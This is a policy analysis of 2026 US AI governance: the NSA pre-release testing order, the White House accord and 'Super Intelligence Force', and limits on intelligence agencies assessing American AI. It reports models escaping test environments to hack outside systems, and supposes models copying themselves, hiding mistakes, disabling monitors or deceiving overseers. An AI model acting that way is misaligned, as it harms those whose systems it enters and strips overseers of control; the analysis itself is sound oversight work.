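5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security.

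The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, such as a power company, and the public release may come weeks after that. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered the government three days would be within the terms.

Developers can skip the whole process. Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still create a license by law. The order also has no procedure for responding if the NSA finds that a model is extremely good at breaking into hospitals' computer systems. Officials could warn the developer and help the hospitals, but they couldn't use the order to stop the release.

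There are good reasons for this design. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to them, and avoids giving criminals a list of useful skills. A threshold based on ability also covers an efficient model that Biden's computation threshold would have missed. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set the threshold at a sensible level.

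The Congressional Research Service identified several other weaknesses. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Companies that take part may get closer help from the security agencies, but can expect probing questions about their models' design and training data. The government would also collect sensitive details about many models in its own systems, which would make those systems attractive to hackers. Trump provided no new money for this work.

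### Which harms the tests cover

| Harm | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Trump's testing scheme (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses a model to hack | Covered | Covered |
| Somebody uses a model to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Covered | Not covered |
| A model evades human control or copies itself | Covered | Not covered |

The gaps in the last column apply only to this scheme. CAISI can still test whether a model helps with weapons when its developer agrees, as the AI Action Plan recommended, and NSPM-11 deals with the control of systems that agencies use.

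A test of hacking ability gives some information about the third harm, because a model that can't break into a network won't do so on its own initiative. But as with the tests in NSM-25, a high score doesn't show whether a model would break in without being told to. Of two models that are equally good at hacking, one might stop at the edge of the network it was told to attack while the other continues into a neighboring network. Both could get the same score and become covered frontier models, although the second is much more dangerous to leave running unattended.

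None of the ten provisions in Sections 2 to 4 of the order is mainly about hazards that arise without a hostile actor. The passage on prosecutions also concerns human culprits. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, including people who use AI agents. A prosecutor would struggle to apply this to a company whose model broke into somebody's server during a test if no one at the company had intended it.

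### The draft that Trump did not sign in May

Trump had planned to sign a stronger version of the order about two weeks earlier. He postponed the signing amid worries about overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access, but the final order asked for 30. Scientific American (2026) reported that the draft was partly a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public.

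The cut from 90 days to 30 matters most for defenders. The NSA may need only days to test how well a model hacks, but a rural hospital can take months to replace old software that the model can attack. For developers, 90 days is a long delay when competitors release new models every few months. Since the scheme is voluntary, a shorter period may also persuade more developers to join, and 30 days with every major developer could be more useful than 90 days with two.

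### Models that left their test environments

Testers usually measure how well a model hacks by giving it practice targets inside a closed set of computers. In mid-2026, models at several companies went beyond these test environments. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that their models had gone beyond the test environment. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) called this the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Basu also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

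These are own-system hazards, but whether they are also misalignment depends on the case. Suppose a tester tells a model to break into a dummy bank but accidentally leaves the internet connection on. If the model mistakes a real bank with a similar name for the target, it is attempting the assigned task but doing it badly. If it recognizes that the bank is real and attacks anyway to finish the task, it is pursuing success in a way that nobody intended. Both cases call for a better-sealed test environment, but the second also requires changes to how the company trains the model.

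The incidents also show a difficulty with the June order, because the NSA's benchmarks presumably require the same kind of exercise. Trump asked for protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property when developers hand over a model. Most of these protect the model from people. He didn't say whether "cybersecurity" includes protecting other people's computers from the model.

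In the accounts by Mascellino and Basu, officials said little about the incidents themselves and talked mainly about who should deal with such problems. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his AI adviser, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Vice President JD Vance favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

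The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had addressed the UN Security Council on AI a few days before, on September 23. According to the law firm Wiley's summary in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), he described American work on testing models, on cybersecurity and on law enforcement against harmful uses of AI. "Harmful uses" refers to misuse, which doesn't include a model leaving its test environment without anyone using it to cause harm. Kratsios also argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

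### The order on "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", as Stanciuc reports.

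For now, the order changes only the name, from "AI" to "SI". The legal definition stays the same, and existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress. Wiley's summary of the order includes no passage on testing or loss of control, so it adds no hazards to the count.

Later federal documents are harder to interpret because "superintelligence" may now refer to ordinary software, such as a program that sorts a department's mail. Researchers normally use the word for a system far more capable than any human, and much of the writing about loss of control concerns such systems. If a document said "Agencies must manage the risks of super intelligence", for example, the official who wrote it might be worried about losing control of a machine or about minor errors in office software.

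### The accord with six companies

On the same day Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name doesn't mean that it covers only superhuman systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that the term refers to AI broadly here too. The meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that developers should slow down or risk losing control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The signed text has no commitment to slow down. Instead, each company agreed to four layers of checks:

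1. Internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
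4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from all of them.

The passages on loss of control in these documents are as follows. The builder is American in every case.

| Document | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Models that could evade human control through deception | Hazard without an enemy |
| Executive Order 14110 | Reports on whether a model could copy itself | Hazard without an enemy |
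| Executive Order 14179 | None | |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | |
| September accord | Companies will monitor their models' alignment | Hazard without an enemy (doubtful) |
| September accord | Companies will ensure that their models don't hack in unintended ways | Hazard without an enemy |

The third of these passages is hard to classify because of its context. "Alignment" clearly has its technical meaning, unlike in Hegseth's January memorandum, since the companies are to monitor the alignment of models. But the signatories linked alignment to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so they may have meant whether a model refuses to help a terrorist, which would fall under "rival's tool".

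The sentence about hacking is much clearer. It is also unusually specific for a document signed by a president, because it describes a fault in which the model itself does the hacking without anyone intending it. Mascellino connects the wording to the companies' own disclosures.

The accord is weaker on enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning it isn't legally binding, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. As reported, the government has no role in checking compliance, and companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. Each company also chooses its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

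Still, the accord could help. A board committee that receives a written warning will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew, which matters if the Times was right about OpenAI. Outside auditors can also start work sooner than a new agency could. The signatories did not rule out turning the four layers into law, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

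### Did policy turn cautious?

Two law firms and Scientific American saw the June order as a change of direction. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. Holland & Knight (2026) saw a "notable shift" from a nearly hands-off approach, and Scientific American called it a major shift. The Congressional Research Service disagreed, finding that the order broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with industry.

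Both views are defensible because they compare the June order with different earlier policies. It is more cautious than Trump's January 2025 order, which had nothing on dangerous capabilities. It mostly adds a more expert tester and a formal process to the voluntary agreements that the government already had. It is less cautious than Biden's order, because companies no longer have to report anything and the tests cover fewer harms. Trump didn't present the June order as a retreat. He opened by promising not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists global leadership in AI among the order's aims.

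The best evidence that the administration's caution was sincere is that it restricted access to an Anthropic model in June, without using the order. A government that was only pretending to worry would be unlikely to disrupt a leading American company's business, especially when it was so keen to win the AI race.

But that action was about what attackers might do with the model. Policy did become more cautious about such misuse during 2026, at least for hacking. The CRS describes a shift from AI *safety*, such as aligning models with human values, toward AI *security*, such as protecting systems from outside attack, and the June order fits that description well.

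Policy on the other fear, of what a model might do by itself, has changed much less. Trump endorsed a sentence about it in September, after the incidents had made it hard to ignore, but left companies to handle it. Biden's order would have required a company to tell the government if red-team tests showed that a large model could deceive its overseers, whereas the accord would require the company to tell a committee of its own board.

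## Why intelligence agencies assess foreign AI and not American AI

US intelligence agencies may lawfully assess whether an American company's AI model could escape human control. But the law restricts how they gather private information about the company, so the assessment would rest largely on what the company chose to disclose. Such assessments are rare mainly because presidents ask the agencies about foreign AI, and because the agencies have been wary of studying Americans since the scandals of the 1970s.

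### What counts as intelligence

The National Security Act of 1947, as amended, defines the agencies' basic terms. In the U.S. Code's *§3003. Definitions* (2023), "foreign intelligence" means information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or about international terrorism. "Counterintelligence" means protection against spying, sabotage and assassination by these same actors. A report that a California company's model might copy itself onto outside computers fits neither definition.

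"National intelligence" is a broader term. Congress redefined it in 2004, in the reforms after the September 11 attacks. It now covers "all intelligence", gathered inside or outside the country, that concerns more than one agency and involves threats to "the United States, its people, property, or interests" or any other matter bearing on national or homeland security. A runaway model could easily meet those conditions, since it might damage property and would concern at least the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

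The difficulty is that Congress wrote that "intelligence" "includes" foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, without saying whether it includes anything else. If the list is complete, national intelligence must always have a link to foreigners or international terrorists. It can cover a purely American danger if the two items are only examples.

The text supports both readings. Congress used "means" when it defined foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, which suggests that it chose the looser "includes" on purpose. In 2004 it also removed "Foreign" from the name of the program that covers the agencies' joint work. However, Congress wrote that the intelligence community "includes" a list of agencies, then set up a procedure for adding others, which would be unnecessary if "includes" always left a list open. The broader reading seems slightly better, but the director's office can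 probably avoid the problem because of how presidents have worded its mission.

### The limits on studying Americans

The oldest limit applies to the CIA, whose director has no "police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions" under the U.S. Code's *§ 3036. Director of the Central Intelligence Agency*. Congress put nearly the same words in the original 1947 act, as quoted by the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford set up in 1975 to investigate the CIA's domestic activities. The commission's *Legal Analysis* concluded that all the agency's functions "must relate in some way to foreign intelligence".

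That rule didn't prevent abuses. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church documented that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and kept files on opponents of the Vietnam War. The NSA had obtained copies of millions of telegrams, and the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. President Ford restricted intelligence work on Americans by executive order in 1976, before the committee finished its work. Congress created a special court for intelligence wiretaps in 1978.

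The current rules are in *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and President Bush last revised substantially in 2008. The order protects "United States persons", which include citizens, permanent residents and any corporation incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Anthropic, OpenAI and most other American AI developers therefore count as US persons. So would the Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, if no foreign government directed and controlled it.

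Agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The order also gives each agency a different mission:

| Organization | What it may produce | How it may collect |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Openly or secretly |
| NSA | Intelligence from intercepted signals, for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Openly or secretly |
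| FBI's intelligence branches | Foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Openly or secretly |
| ODNI | "Information, intelligence, and counterintelligence" | Openly or from public sources |
| Intelligence offices at Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and State | The same as ODNI | Openly or from public sources |

The extra word "information" in the last two rows matters because ODNI may produce information as well as intelligence, so its analysts can write about an American danger without deciding what "includes" means. But the organizations that can cover the most subjects have the weakest means of collection, and those that can spy must look for a foreign connection.

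### An analyst and a California company

Suppose a company in San Diego publishes a safety report on its new model. The report states that in 3 of 1,000 test runs, the model tried to copy itself to another server. An ODNI analyst wants to judge whether it would do this in ordinary use. The report leaves out the records of the three runs, so she can't tell whether the model had misunderstood its task or was trying to avoid being shut down. (The company and the figures are invented.)

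She may read the safety report, the company's research papers, news coverage and anything else public. Executive Order 12333 requires agencies' procedures to let them collect and keep publicly available information about US persons. She could do a fair amount with this, such as comparing the company's figures with its competitors'.

The records of the three runs are private. ODNI may collect information only openly, so she can't obtain them secretly, and she can't have another agency do it for her. For any technique that would need a warrant in a police investigation, such as a wiretap, the Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and nothing here suggests that. A colleague also can't take a job at the company and report back without telling its managers, unless approved procedures allow it and an agency head finds it essential to a lawful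 purpose.

The order makes an exception for information needed to protect the "safety of any persons or organizations". If she had good reason to think the model was about to disable a hospital's computers, this might let her agency keep and share the records. But the exception concerns the kind of information agencies may hold, so it doesn't relax the rules on wiretaps and searches. The order leaves the FBI's ordinary police powers alone, and the FBI could use them if it suspected a crime, but building a model that might misbehave isn't obviously a crime.

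The DNI can ask the company for the records, since the order also allows collection with the consent of the person concerned. The company can refuse, and the order doesn't let her compel it. She may get more from other parts of the government, because department heads must give her access to information relevant to national security unless the law, the president or the Attorney General excludes it. If the Commerce Department's testers have examined the model, she could ask for their results, though trade-secret law or the terms of the testing agreement might prevent them from sharing.

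The director may also send "advisory tasking" to departments outside the intelligence community, and they must respond as fully as they can. For example, the director could ask the Commerce Department to run the test the analyst wants.

She could publish the fact that some American models have tried to copy themselves during tests, along with her estimate of how likely this is to cause harm. Naming the company is probably lawful if the facts are already public. If she relied on records the company had shared in confidence, the procedures on sharing information about US persons would apply, and she would probably write "a US company" instead.

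This habit may explain why Tulsi Gabbard didn't name Anthropic's product when she described the August 2025 extortion case to Congress, though the law probably didn't require her to withhold facts that were already public. The rules could change. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in May 2026, has a section on sharing nonpublic information about US persons.

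The analyst can therefore produce an assessment, but perhaps only with low confidence, because her main evidence would be what the company chose to publish. A company with something to hide would be the hardest to assess.

### If a foreign state steals the model

If Chinese intelligence officers copied the model and ran it in a laboratory near Shanghai, investigating the theft would be counterintelligence, because the theft is espionage. Information about what the laboratory does with its copy would be foreign intelligence, because the laboratory is a foreign organization.

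The CIA may recruit one of the laboratory's engineers, and the NSA may intercept the laboratory's messages. In the United States, the FBI may investigate how the thieves got in. If an employee in San Diego gave them the model on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, the Attorney General could find probable cause to surveil that employee. A federal law published on GovInfo also allows foreign intelligence found in a criminal investigation to be shared with intelligence officials.

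The company itself keeps its protection, so agencies still can't use the theft as an excuse to search its offices for evidence of sloppy testing. But as the victim, it now has a strong reason to cooperate.

The analyst may therefore learn more about the American model from the copy in Shanghai than from the original. If the NSA intercepts a message in which Chinese engineers complain that the model keeps trying to copy itself, she has evidence of a fault that the original probably shares. That complaint would be a normal subject for a classified assessment, but she would not see the same complaint from an engineer in San Diego unless the company passed it on.

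### How much the law explains

The law is a good explanation for why intelligence agencies don't know what happens inside American AI companies, but a poor one for why they don't write about American AI at all. James Clapper wrote his 2016 warnings about accidents and trading algorithms under the 2004 definition and the 2008 version of the order. He named no company, but an assessment can describe a hazard without doing so. Congress also doesn't limit the annual report to foreign threats.

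Three other causes matter more, and officials could change all of them without a new statute.

Executive Order 12333 tells intelligence agencies to collect in line with the president's priorities, and in NSPM-11 Trump gave priority only to foreign AI. The order also lets the director of national intelligence "levy analytic tasks" on the agencies, so the director could still assign work on American models. An analyst who wrote about American models without being asked would be taking time from work the White House had requested.

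Two reasonable customs probably keep intelligence agencies further from American subjects than the law requires. Since the Church Committee, officials have had more to fear from writing a report that looks like spying on Americans than from failing to write one. Analysts also avoid judging American policy, and an assessment of an American company's model would come close to judging the officials who regulate the company.

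Intelligence agencies are most useful for finding out what somebody abroad is hiding. They have no such advantage with an American model, because the developer and outside testers usually know more about it. This is the best argument for leaving the job of assessing American models to somebody else. It is weaker than it first appears, because agencies hire for the subjects they have to cover and could hire more specialists in model behavior if a president wanted regular assessments of it.

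Tasking is probably the most important of the three, because a standing order from the president would protect officials from criticism for breaking with custom and give them a reason to hire experts.

### Precedents for looking inward

In March 2021, ODNI released the summary of an assessment that *domestic violent extremists* posed an elevated threat that year. The term refers to Americans who use violence for political ends without direction from a foreign group. The release shows that the intelligence community can assess a threat that starts at home and tell the public what it found.

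As a precedent, the 2021 assessment is a much better answer to the legal objection than to the practical one. Political violence is a crime, so the FBI already had case files that analysts could use. Executive Order 12333 also lists terrorism for special emphasis, without requiring it to be foreign. The risk that an AI model might misbehave usually involves no crime, and no agency has similar files on it. Congress may also be growing less comfortable with domestic intelligence work, since the intelligence bill of May 2026 has a section headed "Limitation on domestic activities at the National Counterterrorism Center".

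The Department of Homeland Security has published threat assessments since 2020, covering dangers inside the country such as extremist violence, drugs and attacks on infrastructure. Its intelligence office is part of the intelligence community and is also responsible for supporting the department. The office would be a natural choice to assess how AI failures could affect power stations or hospitals, because the department already has the job of protecting them.

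The NSA's tests of how well American models can hack are a more direct precedent, because an intelligence agency is examining American products. But the tests are voluntary, so they raise few of the problems in the San Diego example. They also don't assess the danger as a whole.

The NSA also has a defensive mission. Its director is responsible for the security of *national security systems*, the networks that handle classified information and military operations. On June 12, 2026, Trump strengthened that role in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) so that the NSA could provide "advanced defenses and assistance" to other agencies, as MeriTalk reported. If the Pentagon runs an American model on one of these networks, the NSA could reasonably test whether the model might damage the network. Such testing would protect government computers and wouldn't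 need to count as foreign intelligence.

Senator Mark Warner has also described an NSA report on Anthropic's Mythos model. His description is weaker evidence than the report itself, but if it is accurate, an intelligence agency has already written about a particular American model. It is still unclear whether the agency examined what the model might do by itself or only what hackers might do with it.

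### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had his Senate confirmation hearing in July. Trump framed AI as a race when he said the Force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force*, 2026).

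ABC News lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump wants it to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

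As White House AI czar, Clayton will lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), which is an unusual job for a DNI. He must now both describe the threats from AI and help decide what to do about them, so his analysts may find it awkward to report that a policy he helped write has made Americans less safe.

#### Its powers

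*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that Trump didn't say what powers the Force would have. The Force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). A charter can organize the group's work, but any power over private companies has to come from Congress or from the authority members already have in their own jobs.

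Some of that authority is considerable. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from companies and sue those that deceive consumers, and the Pentagon can set conditions in its contracts. Clayton has the access to other departments' information that the San Diego analyst's case would rely on, but Executive Order 12333 gives him no power to make an AI company answer questions.

The Force has nonetheless told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This goes further than the September accord, which left monitoring to the companies. Stan says the demand covers "rogue behaviour" by models, which would make it one of the few federal requests aimed at hazards from American AI systems. It is unclear what would happen to a company that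 ignored it.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It could work like the one American stockbrokers run under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton knows well. That model requires a regulator with legal power to overrule the industry's body, and no agency yet has such general power over AI developers.

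The Justice Department started a separate Super Intelligence Task Force in November to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", according to *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). Its work, as described there, concerns people who misuse AI, which is to be expected from prosecutors.

#### Two reports due in February

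Clayton's group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal account. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if counted from the announcement, or about February 12 if counted from mid-October.

The next annual threat assessment is also due on February 1, the first Monday of the month, so Clayton will be responsible for two reports on dangers to the country at about the same time. If he warns about faults in American models in the Force's report but omits them from the threat assessment, the law will not be a good excuse, because he could repeat the unclassified findings there.

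### The case for an intelligence role

Intelligence agencies have experts and secure facilities that civilian testers would struggle to match. The NSA can judge whether a model's attack on a network is ordinary or alarming, and it can study dangerous results without much risk of publishing instructions that criminals could use.

Intelligence agencies can also compare AI failures across countries. If a Chinese laboratory and an American company both found that their newest models disabled monitoring software, an agency that knew about both cases could warn that the fault was common to that type of model. A civilian agency might see only the American case and treat it as one company's mistake. According to Daws's summary, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations wants the Force to deal with talks between the United States and China as well as self-regulation. American negotiators would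 need to know what is going wrong in both countries' laboratories.

Finally, a warning in the annual threat assessment would reach senators who might never read a technical paper from the Commerce Department.

### The civil-liberties case against it

The information agencies would need about AI companies is unusually revealing, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. If a model sent a user's private files to a stranger, a useful incident report would include the conversation that led up to it, and could include the files. The company may agree to share these, but the user probably wouldn't know that anyone had asked. A Force that wants incident reports should therefore ask for them with users' names and unrelated conversations removed.

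A company's consent may not be entirely free. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused its contract terms, and a Pentagon official now sits on the Force. A developer that hopes for government contracts may find it hard to refuse a request from the Force.

The most serious problem is that the Force brings together officials whose powers the law has mostly kept apart. The Federal Trade Commission could demand a company's internal records in a consumer case, and Clayton could then ask to see them as information relevant to national security, even though his own office could not have collected them. The Attorney General's procedures would still limit what intelligence agencies did with information about Americans, but only after Clayton had obtained the records.

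The protections are also fairly easy to weaken. Most of them are in an executive order, which a president can rewrite and which, by its own terms, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. *A New Executive Order on Intelligence Activities* (Aftergood, 2008) reported the American Civil Liberties Union's complaint that Bush's 2008 revision had weakened safeguards against domestic spying. The Steady State's *Executive Order 12333*, an essay from a group of former national security officials, argues that these restrictions stop a president from turning foreign intelligence tools on domestic opponents. The essay is about counterterrorism, but its argument applies at least as well to the records of AI companies, which hold far more private conversations than the telegrams the NSA copied.

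The government could get much of the benefit without most of this risk. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies lend equipment, technical knowledge and, with their lawyers' approval, expert staff to any other department. NSA specialists could therefore help the Commerce Department test American models while Commerce kept the records. ODNI's analysts could then use the test results, with personal details removed, to write about the danger in general terms. Testing would still miss faults that a company hid from the testers, but secret surveillance of American companies is a poor way to find them. A better way would be for Congress to pass a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to a civilian agency.

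## What studies of security language in AI policy have found

Researchers who have read US documents on AI mostly agree that officials present it as a contest for leadership, with China as the main rival. They have weaker evidence on how common this language is, and hardly any on whether it persuades anyone. Some critics argue that talk of a race makes AI more dangerous. Other writers reply that the rivalry is real and officials are only describing it.

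### Securitization

The standard account of *securitization* comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarizes the account as holding that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody successfully presents it as a threat to survival that requires extraordinary measures. A flood may therefore not become a security issue even if it kills more people than a terrorist attack, because officials may leave it to engineers and insurers.

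The theory has five main elements:

- a speaker, usually someone with authority
- a thing to be protected, often the state
- a threat to its survival
- an audience whose acceptance the speaker needs
- exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the audience would not normally allow

A speaker who makes the claim is attempting securitization, which succeeds if the audience accepts the claim. The theory does not address whether the threat is real, so a researcher who calls AI "securitized" is not accusing officials of inventing the danger. But the theory's three authors generally preferred that issues be handled through ordinary politics, because an emergency leaves less room for debate.

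The AI Action Plan opens with a statement by Trump that it is "a national security imperative" for the United States to have "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in *EU vs US*, a web comparison of American and European AI plans.

| Element | In Trump's sentence |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The president |
| Thing to be protected | National security, which he ties to dominance in technology |
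| Threat | Unnamed, but presumably any country that might catch up |
| Audience | Unnamed, but probably agencies, Congress, companies and voters |
| Exceptional measures | None |

Trump's attempt to present AI as a security issue is incomplete. He used the vocabulary of security without saying that the country's survival was at stake, and most of his AI plan is ordinary policy. His choice to protect unchallenged dominance matters more, because if security requires such dominance, even a harmless Chinese advance in translation software is a threat.

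### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Buzan and Wæver later used the term *macrosecuritization* for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than one state, such as "the free world" during the Cold War. Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, applied the idea to dangers that could destroy humanity. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), he asked why powerful states often fail to treat such dangers as a common threat and instead protect themselves from each other.

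In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, neither side trusted the other to disarm, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. Both governments knew how destructive nuclear weapons were, but each concluded that it would be more dangerous if only the other had them.

The choice between the two approaches could matter as much for AI. Suppose American testers discover that a new type of model routinely hides its mistakes from its operators. An official trying to protect the nation might classify the finding so that China couldn't use it to build better models, while one trying to protect humanity might tell the Chinese government, because a serious failure in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

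Sears's distinction concerns who is to be protected, which is a separate question from whether a harm requires an enemy. Gabbard's March 2026 warning about machines acting on their own described a harm that could occur without an enemy, but she wanted to protect "the American people". Biden's "shared challenges" of 2022 came closer to macrosecuritization but did not include AI.

### Studies of the press and of speeches

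The largest studies cover journalism. *Mainframes*, a 2020 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI as a race between governments or companies, and recorded whether the writer used the frame to explain the world, used it to urge a change, or criticized it.

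Most uses of the frame were explanations. Americans who used it to urge a change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The number of articles using the frame grew, but its share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, before Dan Coats told Congress about a "global race" in 2019.

The same team then searched a much larger collection. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, began with 7.9 million items from US news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Of these, 3,207, or 2.6 percent, used at least one of four frames:

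| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Uses in 2020 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Competition was easily the most common, but much of it was commercial, which is one reason to be careful with that result. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 uses, or about 30 percent. A company's announcement that its AI product gives customers a "strategic advantage" could count, though it has nothing to do with China.

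The search also missed many articles. It looked for words such as "arms race" or "rivalry" within 20 characters, or about three words, of a mention of AI. When the team read a sample of 250 AI articles, they found six that used a frame the search had failed to catch. That is 2.4 percent of the sample, almost as high as the 2.6 percent the search caught, though the team described it as "only six". If that rate holds for the other 122,000 or so articles, the search missed about 2,900, and the true share of articles with a frame is closer to 5 percent. Most AI coverage still used none of the four frames.

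During their research, Imbrie and colleagues noticed a frame they named "House of Cards", which describes AI systems as brittle and liable to fail in unfamiliar conditions. It was the closest thing to a hazard without an enemy. They suggested studying it but did not count it.

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, examined press coverage for meaning rather than frequency. She argued that American talk of an AI arms race borrows from the older ideas that East and West are civilizations bound to clash and that Asian technology threatens to overrun the West. In her account, readers come to see cooperation as hopeless and Chinese Americans as agents of a foreign power. She linked this to the Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022, which looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions.

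Her examples show that such language exists in US media, but not how typical it is, because she found the articles through daily news alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", then chose the relevant ones. The alerts would probably have missed an article about a Chinese and an American hospital jointly testing an AI tool.

*International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) studied how people talk about AI, including political leaders, civil servants, companies and campaigners in the European Union, Britain and the United States. In a sample of 300,000 words, Stone found four dominant metaphors: a journey, a journey that is also a race, a war and a building project. He thought that industry used its metaphors deliberately and that advocates for safer AI did not. That would matter for policy, because a campaigner who asks the government to "slow down" has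 already accepted that AI is a journey in one direction.

### Studies of official documents

Studies of government texts use far fewer documents and usually rely on close reading. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) analyzed 14 AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. Five were American, including the summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four governments told much the same story: AI is inevitable and will change everything, other countries are competing for it, the outcome is uncertain, and so the nation's leaders must act. But the futures that the governments promised were very different. Bareis and Katzenbach argued that telling these stories helps make them come true, because governments also fund the futures they describe. A country that has spent billions on the AI future it predicted will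 find it hard to choose another.

The most thorough study of race language in government documents is more recent. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 81 official US, Chinese and EU documents from 2016 to mid-2023. They broke each government's account into a setting, a cast of characters and a plot:

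| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it sees itself | The leader, under challenge | A power catching up | One leader among several |
| Main rival | China | The United States, usually implied | China as systemic rival, the United States as competitor and partner |
| Plot | Win the race, or at least don't lose it | Become an AI superpower by 2030 | Compete through trustworthy AI |
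| Main emphasis | Global leadership and military superiority | Economic and social change | Rights, trust and competitiveness |

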